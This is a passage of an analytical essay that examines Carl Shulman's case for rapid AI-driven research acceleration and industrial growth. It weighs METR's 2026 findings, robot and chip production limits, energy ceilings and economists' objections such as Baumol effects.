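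Patel also suspected that a handful of exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, and gave the example of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. If progress depends on such people, a million competent AI copies might add little, particularly since they would all have the same abilities. Shulman accepted that key researchers matter a great deal, but pointed out that fully human-level AI would match them too. Before that, AI could take over their routine work and do some useful things on a scale that no company would pay people for, such as writing a billion programming exercises to train the next model. He also cited solar power and the human genome project, where far more investment brought rapid progress. Those successes needed equipment and experiments as well as people, so they are weaker evidence that adding labour alone would speed up progress.

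In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects to the growth assumptions themselves. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. New drugs approved per billion dollars of research in the United States fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad and Shulman both cite the 18-fold rise in the effort behind better chips, but Thorstad treats it as evidence that the trend cannot last. He adds that fast growth often levels off. In 1960, a well-known model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

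Shulman's calculation answers the point about fishing, because it includes the rising difficulty and shows that the workforce could grow faster than the difficulty does. But it doesn't show that the difficulty will keep rising at the same modest rate. The hardware record covers 20 doublings under one set of methods, and the software figures come from a shorter, less certain record. Thorstad, however, mainly disputes the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he sets aside weaker economic claims as deserving serious consideration. Much of Shulman's argument requires only many copies of AI workers as good as the best people.

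### Evidence from AI developers in 2026

The best evidence so far on the research loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain it.

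The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Many of the tests have clear answers, unlike much real research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent.

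Anthropic's own statements were more cautious at first. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. By November the company was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of research.

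Employees report much larger gains of about 12 times in their own work. Such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Counts of output are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, showed that this could mean either that programming had become at least 23 times faster but had run into other bottlenecks, or that the gain in speed was smaller and researchers had chosen to write much more code. Some of his colleagues dispute the model behind his analysis.

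Still, a large gain for each researcher might only double overall progress. Cotra reasons that progress also comes from more computing for training, so to double it, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, that takes four to nine times the labour, and roughly ten times once the easier ideas have gone. In Cotra's model, halving the software doubling time takes four times the labour, whereas Shulman thought a 50 to 100 per cent gain in productivity might be enough. Starting the loop would therefore take much more capable AI than he suggested in 2023, although if the employees' reports are accurate, Anthropic's AI has already passed that point.

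METR's result shows a faster pace, but the loop also requires the pace to keep rising. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this, though Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, expects the acceleration to continue. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that progress is now 1.7 times as fast because of AI, about five months ahead of their scenario. They forecast that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would choose to keep over the best human researchers.

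METR's assessment was the largest single influence on their forecast, so the forecast is not independent confirmation. The dates also vary with the method. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they fit it to METR's estimate, while extrapolating from employees' reports gives mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the main model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. An error that large is a reason to expect faster progress than they had previously forecast, but also to trust the model's new dates less.

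## How AI workers would build more chips, robots and power supply

Better software can produce only limited gains from a fixed stock of chips. When the software feedback loop slows, further growth requires more chips, electricity and machines. Shulman expects people to do much of the physical work of producing them at first, under the direction of AI.

### People as the first hands

Shulman told Patel that hands would be the scarcest thing a human body provides. AI would supply the thinking, wheels can often replace legs, and billions of smartphones already have cameras and microphones. Robot hands are expensive, partly because poor control software has kept factories from making many of them. Until robot hands improve, an AI could watch a person's work through a phone and explain each step through a headset, so the person would need no training in the trade.

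Shulman sees two large gains from having AI direct human workers. First, average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earn more than $100,000, so expert coaching might make typical workers five to ten times as productive, if we ignore the time it takes to build tools for them. Second, physical motion is only about a tenth of the work in a rich country, since even factory workers spend much of the day looking at things and deciding what to change. If AI did the deciding, people could supply about ten times as much manual labour.

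The last figure requires nearly everyone to do manual work all day. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) assume much less manual work in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note from the research group Forethought. They guess that more productive workers would double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it, and extra manual workers would double it again. They think these changes could together raise output about tenfold within a few years.

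### Converting the car industry

In 2023 the world made a few hundred thousand industrial robots, some of the better ones for about $50,000 each. It also made more than 60 million cars, worth over $2 trillion. Shulman proposes converting car factories to make robots, much as American factories switched to weapons in the Second World War, which took several years without help from AI. Judging by the mass of the cars it makes, he says, the car industry could produce a billion human-sized robots a year.

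The arithmetic is right, since 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 million tonnes, as much as a billion 90-kilogram robots. But the car industry's revenue is only $2,000 per robot. Shulman says cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, but a 90-kilogram robot priced at $50,000 would be worth about 25 times as much per kilogram as a car. The comparison shows that the industry handles enough metal, but not that it could make enough motors, sensors and joints.

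Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a motor move a joint accurately, currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, while most other components would not hold it back. That limit is some 30 times current output, which implies that about 17,000 are now made each year. A billion a year would be 2,000 times the limit. Robot production of all kinds has been doubling about every three years, and at that pace humanoid production would take nearly half a century to reach a billion a year. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but also expects output to stay close to its trend until new factories open.

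Shulman imagines an industry ten times the size of today's car industry that makes 10 billion humanoid robots a year. Human manual labor would soon matter little, and robots would build more robots and the factories to make them. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, defends the assumption that AI could control the robots. In his AI Frontiers essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he argues that an AI able to do every remote job can also operate a robot.

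### Payback time and doubling time

A $50,000 robot that does $200,000 of factory work a year pays for itself in three months. The number of robots may take longer to double, because the buyer can get a second robot that quickly only if a factory with spare capacity already exists. The physical doubling time is how long robots, factories, mines and power plants take to produce a second set of everything.

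A company that uses a factory for ten years charges about a tenth of its cost to each year's output. If the whole industry has to double in one year, Shulman reasons, that year's output must include a second factory, so the capital cost rises about tenfold. He guesses that larger production runs, better technology, expert management at every step and an end to paying for human thinking could cut the cost of a $50,000 robot to about $5,000, which would roughly cancel the increase. He concludes that the number of robots would at first double in less than a year, and later within months.

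However, he still values a robot's work at what a human worker would earn, and that value would fall as robots multiplied. A better estimate would count how much of its own output an economy needs to reproduce itself. Binder did this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. His main result, given in Forethought's July 2026 interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, is that an economy with free labour could double roughly once a year. *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year for robots built with current physical technology.

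A cruder check gives a similar answer. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the American capital stock at $70 trillion, and the country produced about $27 trillion in 2023. If labour were free and all output went into more capital, the stock would double in about 1.8 years, ignoring wear. Much of that stock is housing, which robots don't need, so doubling in a year is plausible. Doubling within months would require machinery several times as productive as today's.

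### Chip factories

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To keep covering its expenses and also buy a second set of plant and equipment out of one year's sales, it would have needed revenue of around $170 billion, or 2.4 times what it had. Shulman thinks buyers could easily afford chip prices that much higher. A chip that pays for itself in 300 hours at today's price would take about a month at 2.4 times the price.

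New equipment would cost more than $100 billion, because that figure is an accounting value after years of depreciation. TSMC's suppliers would also have to expand, which would add to the cost. They include ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the many specialised firms that make parts for those machines.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours also pointed out that chip factories take years to build. Shulman replied that makers of complex products have grown by 30 to 50 per cent a year for many years, which means doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years. He thinks TSMC and ASML could expand faster but hold back because a factory without customers would be ruinous. They also struggle to find and train skilled staff, and AI could provide that skilled labour. In 2023 TSMC earned 6 per cent of its revenue from AI chips and expected the share to reach the teens within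 five years, while Shulman expected it to rise further.

Demand for chips has since grown enormously, but they were still scarce in November 2026. Few suppliers can have doubted that demand during the previous three years, so caution is probably not the only thing slowing construction.

Still, capacity can grow quickly even if each factory takes years to build. If existing industry could build seven new factories at once for every old one, and each took two years, capacity would grow eightfold in two years, doubling every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model. The harder requirement is having enough spare machinery and material to build seven factories at once.

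### Solar power

For solar panels, Shulman starts with energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. The best panels already take less than a year, and thin-film panels in equatorial deserts take about two thirds of a year. As with robots, rapid expansion lengthens the payback time, because the energy used to build a panel factory has to come out of the factory's first year of output.

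He then notes that the price of solar panels fell from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, and supposes that technology could bring roughly another tenfold improvement. Two thirds of a year divided by ten is 24 days, close to his doubling time of one month. This is the weakest of his three estimates. A panel's price includes wages, equipment and profit, so its fall is weak evidence of how far the energy needed to make a panel can fall. The number of panels could also double in one payback period only if all their electricity went into making more panels. If half the electricity ran AI workers and robots, doubling would take about twice as long.

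### What fast-breeding organisms show

Shulman argues from biology that physics allows such speeds. Some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes when they have plenty of food. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day or less, and duckweed can double in a couple of days. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks, and each new fly has a small brain and a body that moves.

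Wiblin objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, which suggests that an economy that makes computer chips might also grow slowly. Shulman accepted the pattern but attributed much of it to the effort of finding food. Farmed chickens with unlimited feed become far larger in six weeks than wild adults. People also spend many years learning, whereas a new chip can run a trained AI immediately.

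These examples show that complex physical systems can double within weeks, but not how to build one from steel and silicon. A cell contains all the machinery it needs to copy itself, but no factory produces its own lithography machines, motors and ore. Fast growth in nature also depends on conditions that somebody would have to create on an industrial scale. And a brain grown like a fly's could not simply load a copy of an existing AI. Shulman told Patel that he preferred not to rely on biological speeds because more conventional assumptions lead to many of the same conclusions.

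### The energy ceiling

Growth on Earth would eventually run out of energy or overheat the planet. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 to 10 per cent of it would provide 1.25 to 2.5 million watts for each of 8 billion people, so Shulman's round figure of a million watts per person is slightly low. He bases his estimate of 50,000 brain equivalents per person on that million watts.

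He also mentions 10,000 human-sized robots per person. At 100 watts each, they would use the whole million watts, leaving no power for the 50,000 brains. With hardware like New Carlisle's, which draws about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the same power would run only about 625 brain equivalents per person, though that is still 5 trillion worldwide.

People now use about 10^13 watts, so Shulman's ceiling is nearly ten doublings away. An economy would reach it in about a decade if it doubled every year, or in less than a year if it doubled every month. The ceiling therefore limits how large the economy could become but does little to slow the early doublings.

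### Calendar time and regulation

Some processes take a fixed time however many workers are available. A crystal may need days to grow, and hot metal needs time to cool. Shulman takes seriously the objection that such delays could limit growth, because human population growth is a real example. It can't go much above 4 per cent a year, which didn't matter until technology began to improve faster than that. He has looked for an industrial process that would impose a similar limit but hasn't found a convincing one. Laboratories can run many experiments at the same time and replace some with simulations.

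Shulman's own account does include a possible, though modest, bottleneck, which is that the first chips of a new design take months to make. Factories can keep producing older designs in the meantime, so the delay would not stop growth, but an economy that doubled every month would double several times before the improved chip was available.

Governments might also forbid the construction, but Shulman argues that a few permissive places would be enough. He thinks the United Arab Emirates would allow robot factories if they could multiply its income a hundredfold, and that rivals would then fear falling behind militarily. Countries that restricted nuclear power never faced that danger. He accepts that the great powers might agree to slow down, perhaps to one doubling a year instead of one a month.

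Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent very fast growth. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, and smugglers defeated the bans. But advanced chips come from a much more concentrated industry than spinning machines did. Shulman says Dutch cooperation is very important to American export controls because of ASML. Without suppliers like ASML, a permissive country would have to build its own chip industry before it could grow as he describes.

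### Baumol effects and weak links

Shulman says economists' most common objection is the Baumol effect. When some industries become much more productive, their prices fall, and industries that improve slowly take a larger share of spending. Farming used to be most of the economy and is now a small part of it in rich countries, so further gains in farming add little to total output. If AI left some kinds of work unimproved, that work could limit growth in the same way.

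Shulman replies that people became vastly richer while farming shrank. If work that only humans can do starts at 1 per cent of the economy and ends at 99 per cent, the rest must have grown enormously. He also doubts that a preference for human service would leave much work for people. A robot nanny could be available all day and do the job better than any person. If people had similar incomes, paying for an hour of human care would take about an hour of one's own work. That argument is weaker if a few people own most of the chips and can afford to hire everyone else.

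Erdil and Besiroglu quantify the objection. They suppose that AI provides unlimited amounts of most work, while a fraction *f* still needs people. The increase in output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. If everyone moves into the work that still needs people, output rises by a factor of *f* to the power −1/(1 − σ). If nobody moves, the exponent is −σ/(1 − σ).

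| Work that still needs people | σ | Output if everyone moves into it | Output if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 10% | 1/3 | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 25% | 1/2 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 1/3 | 8 times | 2 times |

They consider the last row pessimistic. Even in that row, an eightfold rise within eight years would mean growth of 30 per cent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth. The same rise over 30 years would mean about 7 per cent a year. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as how much work remains. The table also assumes unlimited AI labour, but AI workers need robots before they can do physical work.

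In another of their models, growth comes only from investment in more AI workers and other capital, with no new technology. If the hardware for one worker costs $15,000, based on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, growth passes 30 per cent when people save a fifth of their income. If each worker needs ten times as much computing, people would have to save all their income to reach the same growth rate. The model leaves out robots. Adding one $50,000 robot per worker raises the required saving rate from 20 to about 56 per cent, although cheaper chips and robots would lower it.

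Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own. Taking the objections together, they give about even odds of explosive growth this century if AI can do nearly all work. Shulman recommends their review to sceptical economists, but he gave feedback on it, so it is not a fully independent check on his view.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones expects a much slower start. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. He calls such remaining tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes the published essay, cites it as a reason to expect little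 extra growth in the medium term.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, which is impossible but indicates explosive growth. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over in each year.

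Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Jones and Tonetti assume that plenty of one kind of work does little to make up for a shortage of another. They project slower growth mainly because the last human tasks take decades to automate. Shulman assumes that AI can learn all of these tasks, and Jones largely agrees with him about what would follow. McDowell (2026) reports Jones saying that growth would explode in standard models if AI and robots could do every task, and that he sees no reason why much faster growth couldn't come within 25 years.

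They disagree more about how soon the remaining tasks will be automated. Jones gives the example of car plants, where robots weld and paint but people still thread the wiring through each car's body. AI could coach more people to do such jobs, but until robots can do them, the number of available people limits how many robots a converted car factory can build.
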